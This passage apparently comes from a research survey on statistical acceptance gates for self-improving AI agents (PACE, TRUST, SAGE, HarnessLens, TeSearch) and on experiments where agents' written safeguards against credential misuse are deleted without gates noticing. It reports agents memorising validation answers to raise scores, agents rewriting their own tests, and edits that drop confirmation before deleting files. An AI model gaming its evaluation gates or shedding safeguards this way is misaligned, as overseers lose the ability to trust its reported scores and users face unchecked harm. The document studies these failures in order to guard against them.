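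### Many decisions on one small set of tasks

Suppose a candidate changes the result on 10 of 40 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a repair or a new failure. The candidate doesn't change the agent's expected score, but it has a 38% chance of repairing more tasks than it breaks, in which case the greedy rule adopts it. The rule would adopt about 11 of 30 such candidates. Now suppose each change has only a 40% chance of being a repair, so the candidate lowers the agent's score by 2 tasks out of 40 on average. It still has a 17% chance of repairing more tasks than it breaks, and the greedy rule would adopt about 5 of 30 such candidates.

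Statisticians call this problem multiple testing. A researcher who tests 30 useless drugs, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, should expect one or two apparent successes. To compensate, the researcher would normally require stronger evidence from each test. The greedy rule requires very little evidence for any candidate and does not correct for the number tested.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a case in which the greedy rule adopted a harmful edit. The edit changed a coding agent's instruction from stopping at the first program it could parse to stopping at the first program that would pass the first example in the problem. Of 40 validation problems, the agent did better on 4, worse on 2 and the same on 34. Its average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the rule adopted the edit. On 300 other problems, the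 score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. The validation results were very weak evidence for the edit, because with six changed results, an edit with no real effect would produce at least four improvements about a third of the time.

Reusing the same tasks can also lead to overfitting, as with SEAL's audit, and giving the proposer feedback from those tasks can make the overfitting worse. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used the same questions both to give the proposer feedback and to decide what to keep. Over ten rounds, the average score on these questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the average score was 5.1 points above its starting level after one round but 2.2 points below it after ten.

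In one of these runs, the agent stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga album in its memory, along with the answer. It then answered that question correctly, which raised the validation score. But the system also retrieved this memory for an unrelated question that contained the word "album". This caused it to pass fewer passages to the agent, leaving out one the agent needed. On the test questions, the edit made 13 results worse and none better.

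### How often greedy adoption goes wrong

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how noise affects which edits are adopted, using Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that solved school mathematics problems. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the agent's prompt. The acceptance rule used 40 development tasks, and an audit on 120 held-out tasks then tested whether each adopted edit had really helped.

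In one condition, ZayxShawn added a harmful instruction to the starting prompt, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement among otherwise noisy proposals. In the other, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly between runs. The table gives false and harmful edits as shares of all the edits the greedy rule adopted, and changes in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. PACE is the statistical rule ZayxShawn proposes.

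| Condition | Model size | Greedy adoptions per run | False | Harmful | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| One real improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +0.54 | +0.74 |
| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | – | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| No large improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | – | −0.03 | −0.01 |
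| No large improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When one real improvement was available, PACE adopted that edit and no others in every run. When none was available, it adopted about one edit every three runs with each of the two smaller models, and these adoptions were apparently false. It adopted none with the largest model. The greedy rule behaved similarly on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, where it adopted 12 to 16 edits per run when no large improvement was available, and 67% to 93% of those adoptions were false.

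False adoptions include neutral changes as well as harmful ones, so the high false shares do not show that most adoptions did damage. With the largest model, none of the 13.3 adoptions per run raised the audited accuracy, but the total change was 0.00, so nearly all of them must have been neutral. Only the smallest model showed a fairly clear decline. The difference between +0.54 and +0.74 is also uncertain, because the greedy results varied widely across the five runs (standard deviation 0.30). The experiment is strong evidence that a greedy rule keeps adopting changes that don't improve the agent, but weaker evidence that these changes usually make it worse.

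### Testing by betting

PACE runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, so neither gets an easier set. It counts a task as a win if only the candidate solves it and a loss if only the incumbent does, and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a win should be no more likely than a loss.

The rule then places imaginary bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each changed result. A win therefore multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. PACE adopts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. A successful candidate might produce this sequence:

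| Changed result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

If wins and losses are equally likely, wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, which averages to 1, so the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. If, among many candidates with no real effect, more than one in 20 reached a wealth of 20, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible with fair bets. The rule therefore has at most a 5% chance of adopting such a candidate. This limit holds even though the rule checks the wealth after every result and can stop at any time, because it covers the chance of ever reaching 20. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate does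 not keep that rate if the tester keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result.

To be accepted, a candidate needs eight wins with no losses, ten with one loss, or eleven with two. The edit that Gao and colleagues traced, with four improvements and two declines, would have ended with a wealth of about 1.3. The typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, which fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, would have ended with about 0.27.

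Stopping early also saves evaluations. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PACE used 1,712 evaluations on development problems, 18% fewer than the greedy rule's 2,080. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks gave the same results as PACE when there was a large improvement to find, but it has to use all of its tasks every time.

### A limit for each decision or for the whole run

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Over 30 candidates that bring no improvement, it allows an average of 1.5 false adoptions and, if the decisions are independent, a 79% chance of at least one. The actual risk is often much lower. For example, a neutral candidate that changes just 10 results can pass PACE only if the first eight are all wins, which has a probability of 1 in 256.

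The limit also depends on the tasks being a fair sample. An agent whose memory contains the answer to a development question will win on that question regardless of how the memory affects its other work, so the bets are no longer fair. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the proof does not cover edits shaped by earlier rounds on the same tasks, and relies on the experiments to show that this matters little. Using new tasks in every round would restore the guarantee.

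A rule can instead limit errors over the whole run. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability of ever adopting a bad change, while a rule called TRUST limits the expected share of adopted changes that are bad.

### Giving regressions more weight

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a rule that takes account of the broken tasks an average score hides. SAGE counts each broken task as λ repairs, where λ is at least 1. With w repairs and l broken tasks, an edit must satisfy three conditions:

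1. The weighted gain w − λl is positive.
2. A significance test supports the claim that repairs outnumber broken tasks by more than λ to 1 in general.
3. The edit breaks no more than a set fraction of the tasks that the current version solves.

The test calculates how often chance would produce at least w repairs among the w + l changed results if the true ratio were exactly λ to 1. These are its results for three edits:

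| Repaired | Broken | Probability if λ = 1 | Probability if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 5%, the edit that repairs nine tasks and breaks one passes if repaired and broken tasks count equally, but fails if broken tasks count double. If λ = 1 and the threshold and the cap are both 100%, SAGE becomes the greedy rule.

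Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with the greedy rule on five benchmarks and four models, using the SkillOpt optimizer to propose edits to a skill document. Their regression rate is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks. SAGE had a lower regression rate than the greedy rule in 19 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and model, and the same rate in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, SAGE reduced the regression rate from 36.5% to 0% and raised the final score from 34.2 to 48.8. Its final score was higher in all 20 combinations, by an average of 8.7 points. A version with the paired comparison but no significance test achieved 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from comparing results task by task.

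The results are impressively consistent across models and benchmarks, but the size of the benefit is less certain. Wang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, and they tuned SAGE's three settings on held-out data, while the greedy rule has no settings to tune. Some of the measured regressions may also be chance differences between runs rather than effects of an edit. The statistical guarantee covers a single comparison between two fixed versions, and Wang and colleagues state that it does not limit errors over a whole run.

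### An error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a confidence bound. It sets a total error budget δ for a run of B rounds and allows round t an error probability of

δₜ = δ / (t × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B

The allowances add up to δ, so the probability of adopting any harmful change during the run is at most δ. With a budget δ of 10% and 30 rounds, the first round gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.25% and the last 0.08%, so accepting a change requires stronger evidence as the run continues. In a variant, only candidates that pass a quick screening test use up the budget, which leaves more of it for promising ones.

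In its simplest form, the rule compares the two versions in n paired trials. If every difference lies between a and b, it accepts the candidate when

average gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δₜ) / (2n)) > 0

The subtracted term is a safety margin that comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to differ from its true mean. The proof assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluation stays the same throughout the run.

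Wu and colleagues tested the rule mainly on changes to training settings, not on language-model agents. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification benchmark, it accepted one of ten proposals, which raised accuracy from 56.1% to 61.6% in 30 paired training runs. On ImageNet-100, a proposal seemed to add 2.9 points in four short screening runs. However, a proposal that reached the 12 longer confirmation runs scored 4.0 points below the incumbent, and the rule rejected it. The screening runs were less than half as long as the confirmation runs, so longer training, as well as noise, may explain why the apparent gains disappeared.

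The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed range of differences, as the CIFAR-100 result also shows. If differences could range from −100 to +100 points, the formula would require an average gain of at least 39 points from 30 pairs, even if that one test used the entire 10% budget. Certifying a gain of 5.5 points requires a much narrower assumed range.

Wu and colleagues also describe a betting version in which wealth carries over from one candidate to the next. Their published algorithm does not reset the wealth after an adoption, so strong evidence for a good candidate could help a later harmful one pass. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes no bet has a positive expected return.

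*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system called SEA that uses a similar budget. Its certificates are audit records that list each decision, the part of the error budget it used and the evidence for it. The number of rounds need not be known in advance, because the allowance for the k-th test is proportional to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), and these allowances have a finite sum even over infinitely many tests. The error rate falls slowly, at nearly the same rate as in the exception Scrivens identified to his theorem about classifier gates.

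SEA tests a change to the agent's harness by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculating a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts an allowance in case the edit changes the situations the agent later works in. SEA accepts the edit if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. The allowance is useful only if developers know how strongly an edit can affect those situations. Sengupta relies on published guarantees for the separate parts and says that whether the combination is safe is an open question.

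On 52 software problems, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the harness gate out of these runs because it took too long, so the results provide no evidence about the gate's error rate.

### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

Gao and colleagues' rule, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by at least a set margin. It allows some bad changes because a rule meant to block all of them can end up accepting almost nothing. The main experiments use a margin of 10 points and a limit of 30%.

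TRUST also uses betting, but the wealth it requires depends on how many changes it has already accepted. If it divides the 30% equally over 30 rounds, each round gets 1 percentage point. After R adoptions, the rule is allowed an (R + 1)% chance of accepting a bad candidate, so the required wealth is 100/(R + 1). The first adoption needs a wealth of 100, the second 50 and the tenth 10.

The rule can become less strict as adoptions accumulate because each bad change then makes up a smaller share of the total. If TRUST accepts a bad candidate after R earlier adoptions, the run will end with at least R + 1 adoptions, so this one adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the bad share. Multiplying that by the (R + 1)% probability of accepting it gives an expected contribution of at most 1% per round, or at most 30% over 30 rounds. A language model may give promising candidates a larger part of the budget before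 the test begins. If it misjudges them, TRUST may miss improvements, but the limit still holds.

The 10-point margin makes the rule more permissive. A candidate needs only enough evidence that it is less than 10 points worse, not that it helps. A task with the same result under both versions counts slightly in the candidate's favour, whereas PACE ignores it. The guarantee therefore does not cover changes that each make the system 5 points worse, and several of those could add up to a large loss. In tests on HotpotQA, TRUST adopted nothing with a margin of zero. With a margin of 10 points, it gained 11.6 points, and 10% of its adoptions were false. With a margin of 15 points, it gained the same amount, but 58% were false.

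TRUST also corrects for reusing validation tasks, assuming that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look better by at most a fixed amount, set at 2 points in the main experiments. In the demonstration with 20 reused questions, the difference between validation and test gains grew by about 2.7 points per round, so a 2-point allowance might have been too small there. The main experiments used a pool of 200 tasks, so reuse should inflate scores more slowly, but Gao and colleagues give no method for estimating the right correction from data.

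### What stricter rules miss

Gao and colleagues compared these rules over 30 rounds, with up to 40 validation tasks per round and a separate test set of 300 tasks. They used three benchmarks (HotpotQA, a reading benchmark and a programming benchmark), with two models per benchmark and five runs per model. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model. A false adoption is an accepted change that did not raise the test score, and the largest drop is the biggest fall in test score during a run.

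| Rule | False share of adoptions | Improvements accepted | Final gain (points) | Largest drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding) | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein) | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

The Bernstein version of the Statistical Gödel Machine uses a margin that also depends on how much the results vary. With only 40 tasks, neither version had much chance of accepting a change. Gao and colleagues gave them a generous error budget of 50%, but the Hoeffding formula still requires a measured gain of 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the last. The zeros in the false-adoption column therefore reflect a lack of adoptions, and don't show that the rules can tell good changes from bad ones. By contrast, Wu and colleagues'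 accepted proposal on CIFAR-100 was tested with 30 long training runs for each version, at least 15 times as much training as in the screening stage.

Despite its false adoptions, the greedy rule finished slightly ahead of PACE on average and only 1.2 points behind TRUST. Many of those adoptions must have been harmless, or later improvements made up for them. The main benefit of the statistical rules was that the agent almost never got worse along the way. That matters more if people use the agent throughout the process than if developers can wait until the end and choose the best version.

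The starting agents also contained deliberate defects, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first article title shown. A single repair could add many points, so PACE could reject 92% of the improvements and still achieve most of the available gain. A mature agent might have only small improvements left. Some of the rejected improvements were probably not real, though, because some neutral edits will look helpful even when tested on 300 tasks.

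In ZayxShawn's experiment with a milder defect, removing the defect raised accuracy by about 0.18. The greedy rule gained the full 0.18, although 17% of its adoptions were harmful. PACE made no false adoptions but gained only 0.14, because it can miss moderate improvements. An improvement of 0.18 gives about seven more wins than losses on 40 tasks, and PACE requires at least eight, so it adopts such an edit only when results on the development tasks are somewhat better than average. For a developer who cares only about the final score, the greedy rule was the better choice here.

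Very small gains are much harder to confirm. Suppose an edit repairs 12% of tasks and breaks 10%, for a real gain of 2 points. About 55% of the changed results are wins, but if a rule stakes half its wealth on each changed result, its wealth grows in the long run only if at least 63% are wins. PACE would therefore probably reject this edit however many tasks it used. Even with the ideal stake of about 9%, a betting rule would typically need about 3,300 tasks, each run with both versions. Developers who expect many small gains can accept a higher error rate, run more tests or combine several edits into one candidate, although a harmful edit may then go unnoticed among useful ones.

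### Harm that the score does not measure

All these rules test whether a difference in the measured score is real. In the earlier example, an agent stops asking for confirmation before it deletes files. If it then finishes ten more tasks within the time limit and fails one that it used to solve, the results, in the order shown in the betting table, bring PACE's wealth to 28.8, and PACE adopts the change. This is not a statistical error, because the gain in the score is real.

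SAGE's extra weight on broken tasks does not help either, because no task fails when the agent skips the confirmation. A statistical rule can count this loss only if the benchmark includes tasks that the agent fails when it deletes a file without asking. A later section covers experiments in which significance tests accepted edits that deleted safeguards.

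## Comparisons of two acceptance rules on the same candidate changes

In most experiments described so far, each acceptance rule controlled its own run, so the rules soon faced different candidates. A better final score could come from better decisions or from luck in which changes were proposed. Researchers can separate these two causes by logging the candidates from a single run, applying a second rule to the same records and counting the disagreements.

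Suppose a log contains 100 candidate changes. A proxy rule accepts 50 of them and a stricter rule accepts 30, including 25 that the proxy rule also accepts. The rules disagree on 30 candidates, 25 accepted only by the proxy rule and 5 accepted only by the stricter rule. Determining which rule was right about these 30 requires another measurement, such as results on tasks that neither rule used. The log also can't show what would have happened later if the system had used the other rule. A system that had kept one of the 25 changes accepted only by the proxy rule would have met different failures afterwards and proposed different repairs.

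Ideally, researchers would apply a proxy rule, a rule based on task-level evidence and a rule based on safety metadata to the same candidates. None of the studies described here does this, so the comparison has to be pieced together from studies that compare two rules, and none of those includes a rule based on safety metadata. A survey by Pu and colleagues describes a related gap: evaluations of systems that revise their own improvement procedure focus on capability gains and seldom also check whether constraints still hold and people can still intervene.

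### Repairing one failure and damaging something else

The self-healing harness of Tayebati and colleagues, described earlier, replays recorded sessions to test the instructions that an agent writes for itself. Replay settled 803 decisions, which together allow a fuller comparison with a gate that looks only at the original failure:

| Result of the replay | Instructions | Gate that checks only the failure | Actual gate |
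|---|---|---|---|
| Failure improved, no case got worse | 420 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Failure improved, protected behaviour got worse | 211 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Failure did not improve | 172 | Rejects | Rejects |

The simpler gate would have accepted 631 instructions, while the actual gate accepted 420. The 211 extra instructions make up 55% of the actual gate's rejections, 26% of all decisions and 33% of the simpler gate's acceptances. The 33% is the closest of these figures to the share of adopted instructions that are harmful, if "harmful" means that some measure fell by at least 0.05 in a replayed case.

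The real share could be higher, because the gate replayed at most two protected cases in each round, did not choose them for their relevance to the new instruction, and missed damage to anything else. It could also be lower, because the gate made many comparisons and rejected an instruction after a single decline. Four measures in each of five sessions give 20 chances of a decline. If each measure had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 or more through ordinary variation between runs, the gate would reject a harmless instruction 46% of the time. Nobody has measured the actual probability. Language models also scored several of the measures, and during development they wrongly marked agents down for using the harness's own tools, an error the researchers corrected before the reported runs.

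In the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, replay was impossible, so the harness checked only whether the original failure came back in later sessions. This check rejected no changes. It was also easy to pass, because by default the harness counted the failure as having occurred in every earlier session.

Tayebati and colleagues planned but did not carry out a run in which every instruction would take effect immediately. They point out that such a run would not have involved the same 211 proposals. The rejected instructions might also have proved harmless in use, or a later check of all the active instructions might have caught the damage. They instead compared agents with the whole harness to agents without it. Agents with the harness had higher task-completion scores in all 16 pairs of runs, though only two of the differences were statistically clear, and the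 comparison does not separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the instructions.

Judging changes one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the harness raised the score of an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but lowered it by 0.016 in the last quarter. Over the same period, the average number of active instructions, all of which had passed the gate individually, rose from 13 to 70. The researchers suggest that the instructions may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. The decline was the only statistically clear trend among the five configurations they examined, and three of the five improved over time, so it may be partly due to chance.

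### Whether the edit caused the gain

A candidate can also score higher for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessLens, which edits an agent's instructions, skills and tool descriptions and tries to rule out such gains. For each candidate, it picks at least five tasks, some that the edit should fix and some that it might break. It compares two runs of each task under the candidate with two under the incumbent. One language-model session describes how the agent's behaviour changed, without seeing the edit. A second session then sees the edit and judges whether it explains the change.

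Xu and colleagues call an improvement attributable if the records connect it to the edited component. BIRD is a benchmark of questions that the agent answers by querying a database. In one BIRD run, several tasks asked for a highest or lowest value and depended on the same choice in writing the query. An edit addressed that choice, the agent solved a task it had failed before, and the gate accepted the edit. Another candidate in a BIRD run added a skill that the agent never used during the tests. The gate rejected it because there was no reason to credit the skill with any change in the results.

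The gate requires at least one attributable improvement and no attributable regression. The candidate must then raise the pass rate on a second batch, made up mostly of new tasks. Xu and colleagues went back to 19 decisions from four runs and asked what a metric-only rule would have done if it accepted any candidate with a higher pass rate on the first batch:

| First batch | Gate accepted | Gate did not accept | Total |
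|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate rose | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Pass rate did not rise | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 19 |

The metric-only rule would have accepted 10 candidates, twice as many as the gate. In the largest disagreement, the gate rejected a candidate that raised the pass rate by 50 percentage points because the language model could not trace any repaired task to the edit. The gate also accepted a candidate that the metric-only rule would have rejected. Its pass rate fell by 10 points on the first batch, but it repaired its target behaviour without an attributable regression and then passed the second batch.

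The comparison somewhat favors the gate, which could use two batches while the metric-only rule was limited to one. Task selection can also bias the scores. Until HarnessLens accepts its first edit, it reuses the incumbent's initial runs, and it selects some tasks because those runs failed. Suppose the agent normally solves a task in 30% of attempts but happened to fail both initial runs. Even with a useless edit, new attempts would succeed 30% of the time on average, an apparent gain of 30 points on that task. Tasks selected because the agent had solved them create the opposite error, so the overall bias depends on the mix. In the Terminal-Bench run, HarnessLens never accepted an edit, so all the comparisons used the initial runs, including one in which a candidate gained 40 points without any attributable repair.

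Attribution has its own weakness, because it depends on a language model's reading of the records. Nobody independently established which rule was right in the seven disputed cases.

Xu and colleagues did test a metric-only version of HarnessLens in separate runs. These are the numbers of held-out test tasks that the final agents solved:

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Initial agent | Metric-only rule | Attributable evidence |
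|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 40 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Banking customer service | 67 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| BIRD | 72 | 27 | 27 | 33 |

The metric-only rule brought almost no improvement, but its final agents did no worse than the initial one, which suggests false adoptions more than harmful ones. Agents selected using attributable evidence solved 11 more of the 179 tasks, with one run per benchmark and one attempt per task. If the results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +16 percentage points.

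A strict rule also needs tasks that test the behaviour each edit is meant to change. When the researchers kept the attribution requirement but tested every candidate on a fixed or random set of ten tasks, the final agent scored the same as the initial one on all three benchmarks. Many of those tasks did not test the relevant behaviour, so candidates often failed to show an attributable improvement.

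### Checking the decisions on unseen tasks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, supply the independent check that the other comparisons lack. Their agents trade in a simulated market and keep a skill document that they revise after each episode. At each revision, the agent proposes several new versions, and an acceptance rule either saves one or keeps the current document. The researchers then test every version on episodes that played no part in the choice. They compared open acceptance with a safeguarded rule, which requires a better validation score and limits how many validation cases may get worse:

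| Measure | Open | Safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and unseen episodes agree | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Helpful candidates that the rule selected | 52.9% | 41.9% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The safeguards halved the figure for harmful changes but raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. Open acceptance had no missed improvements even though it selected only 52.9% of the helpful candidates. This is probably because it never kept the current document when a better one was available, although it often chose the wrong replacement.

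Lin and colleagues do not define the denominators of the last two rows, and the comparison of harmful adoptions depends heavily on them. Suppose there were 100 helpful candidates. The open rule would select about 53 of them, and if those were 9.3% of its adoptions, it would adopt about 569 updates in total. The same calculation gives about 142 for the safeguarded rule, a quarter as many. If the harmful percentages, 12.4% and 6.2%, are shares of adoptions, harmful adoptions fell from about 71 to 9. If they are shares of all decisions, harmful adoptions only halved while total adoptions fell by three quarters, so an adopted update was twice as likely to be harmful under the safeguards. In a separate table on the effect of the safeguards, harmful updates fell by only 3.3 percentage points and missed improvements rose by 15.1.

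Validation results agreed with results on unseen episodes only slightly more than half the time under either rule, so the safeguards did not make validation a better guide. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguarded rule was more stable mainly because it accepted fewer updates. Noise may partly explain the poor agreement. When they tested one saved skill document 50 times on the same familiar episode, the agent using it had an average advantage of 0.82 over an agent without a skill document, with a standard deviation of 0.91. A rule that uses only a few validation runs could easily rank such documents wrongly. When the agent proposed four candidates instead of one, the best candidate was better, but the gap between it and the one the rule saved was wider.

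The safeguarded rule missed improvements, but agents using it still did better on unseen episodes of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, and lost less of what they had learned. A rule can miss many improvements and still produce better agents if the updates it rejects would have done more harm than good overall.

### When worse results on old tasks may be justified

The safeguards in these studies treat a decline on earlier tasks as damage, but the earlier tasks may no longer represent the work ahead. Lin and colleagues give an example from SkillBoost, one of the systems they tested. The agent had completed three tasks in a market where prices followed one pattern, and then a fourth after the pattern had reversed. Three of its candidate skill documents changed the validation scores as follows:

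| Candidate | Average change on three earlier tasks | Change on new task | Average change on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.68 | +3.38 | +0.34 |
| B | −2.94 | +12.14 | +0.83 |
| C | +5.29 | −8.92 | +1.74 |

A rule that maximises the average would choose C, although C did much worse under the new pattern. A rule that considers only the two most recent tasks would choose B. SkillBoost accepted none of them because it requires that fewer than 25% of the validation tasks get worse. With only four tasks, it therefore rejects any change that makes even one task worse.

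Rejecting B may have been a mistake if the new pattern lasts, but otherwise accepting it would have sacrificed useful behaviour for a large gain on one task, which may have been luck. The validation scores alone can't show which is the case. SAGE has the same problem, because its extra weight on broken tasks makes sense only if the agent should still solve them in the same way. A designer can reduce the problem by retiring protected cases that no longer reflect real work, but someone outside the loop should make that decision.

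### Stronger tests of existing behaviour

Many code edits are meant to preserve the old behaviour. When an agent rewrites part of its harness to run faster or use fewer tokens, any other difference is a mistake. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, tested such edits with the tests that came with the software and with suites generated by their system, TeSearch, and compared the two.

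TeSearch asks a language model for many test suites for the current code. It scores each suite by how much of the code it runs and how many mutants (copies of the code with a small deliberate change) it detects. It selects the smallest suite among those with the best combined score, because the agent must run the suite on every candidate edit. The suite is complete before the agent proposes an edit, so the edit can't influence the tests. In Guo and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, agents could rewrite their tests along with the policy.

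To compare the tests, GPT-5.4 wrote revisions of eight modules of mini-SWE-agent. The researchers asked for some that preserved the module's behaviour and some that changed it, often through a plausible mistake. For example, storing the result of a function saves time, but it causes errors if the function reads information that keeps changing. Two people checked the revisions, and 470 remained:

| Revisions | Number | Rejected by the software's own tests | Rejected by TeSearch |
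|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | 217 | 55 (25.3%) | 130 (59.9%) |
| Preserved behaviour | 253 | 0 | 10 (4.0%) |

TeSearch caught more behaviour changes than the software's own tests in every module. The largest gains were in code that reads the model's output or prepares text for the model. In the module that extracts commands from the model's text, the software's own tests caught 1 of 25 changes and TeSearch caught 14. Besides checking that a module does its job, as ordinary tests do, tests selected for detecting mutants check details such as a separator or a default value. TeSearch took 3.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 5.9 for the software's own tests, and needed no model calls.

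Even so, TeSearch let through 40% of the behaviour-changing revisions. Of the 330 revisions it accepted, 87 (26%) changed the module's behaviour, compared with 162 of the 415 (39%) that passed the software's own tests. These shares depend on the mix of revisions the researchers requested, and a real loop might propose far fewer faulty ones.

A change in behaviour is also not necessarily harmful. Cheng and colleagues' labels record whether a revision preserved the module's behaviour, so the 59.9% figure doesn't measure how often the tests catch harmful changes. A suite generated from faulty code might reject an edit that fixes the fault, because the fix changes the module's behaviour. The 4.0% false-alarm rate doesn't cover such cases, because it counts only revisions that preserved behaviour. The tests are therefore best suited to edits meant to preserve behaviour. For an edit meant to change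 what the agent does, a developer would have to decide which failed tests describe behaviour worth keeping.

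## Experiments on safeguards lost while scores stay good

Tests of existing behaviour protect a safeguard only if at least one test fails when the safeguard is missing. This is hard to ensure when several safeguards prevent the same harm, because the others still block it after one is lost. *Masked Erosion* measured how often acceptance rules let such safeguards disappear, and what happened to the agents afterwards.

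### Four safeguards and sixteen combinations

The researchers used two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent keeps notes with login details for several apps. Some tasks contain a trap: the note for the app holds another user's credentials, and using them counts as harm. In OpsSim, the agent clears stale entries from an operations service, and the trap is a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Ordinary code detects the harm in both environments, without an LLM judge.

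Each agent starts with four written safeguards. In AppWorld they are:

- **Owner label:** every note names the user it belongs to.
- **Match rule:** the agent may use noted login details only if they match the requester's own.
- **Account check:** after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule:** the agent may use only the requester's credentials and never acts for anyone else.

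Four safeguards can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and the researchers measured harm on the trap tasks for every one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their main model, the results were:

| Safeguards present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Owner label, alone or with any others (8 combinations) | 0% |
| Match rule, account check and general rule | 0.8% |
| Match rule and general rule | 2.5% |
| Match rule and account check | 0.8% |
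| Match rule | 0.8% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% |
| General rule | 16.7% |
| Account check | 41.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

A combination counts as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. A deletion is masked if the agent is protected both before and after it. The margin is the smallest number of further deletions that could leave the agent unprotected. In this table, the owner label and the match rule each suffice alone, and no combination without them is protected, so the margin is 2 with both, 1 with only one and 0 with neither. The account check looks weak partly because the harm detector counts the check as misuse when the agent has logged in to the wrong account. If that call is ignored, the account check also suffices alone and the starting margin is 3.

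The margin can shrink unnoticed, as in one loop whose gate ran the incumbent and the candidate on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. The gate accepted a candidate that solved more tasks than the incumbent, unless the candidate caused harm on a trap task where the incumbent had not.

| Round | Proposed deletion | Decision | Harm rate afterwards | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
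| 1 | Account check | Accepted | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | Owner label | Accepted | 2.5% | 1 |
| 3 | General rule | Accepted | 0.8% | 1 |
| 4–8 | Match rule | Rejected each time | 0.8% | 1 |

The final agent, with only the match rule left, caused harm in 2.5% of runs on fresh trap tasks, still below the threshold. Given the same instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused credentials in 57.5% of runs.

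The gate was unlikely to detect the loss. After a masked deletion, the harm rate is at most 5%, so four trap tasks have at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of revealing new harm. The measured rate of new harm was 1.6%, which four tasks would reveal about 6% of the time. In contrast, deletions that left the agent unprotected caused new harm on 42% of trap tasks, which four tasks would reveal about 89% of the time.

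### Safeguards lost by chance

The researchers ran 411 loops under ten acceptance rules, and a loop normally lasted eight rounds. In 393 of the loops, they planted the deletions. Each round, they proposed removing one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random, and the gate accepted or rejected the change.

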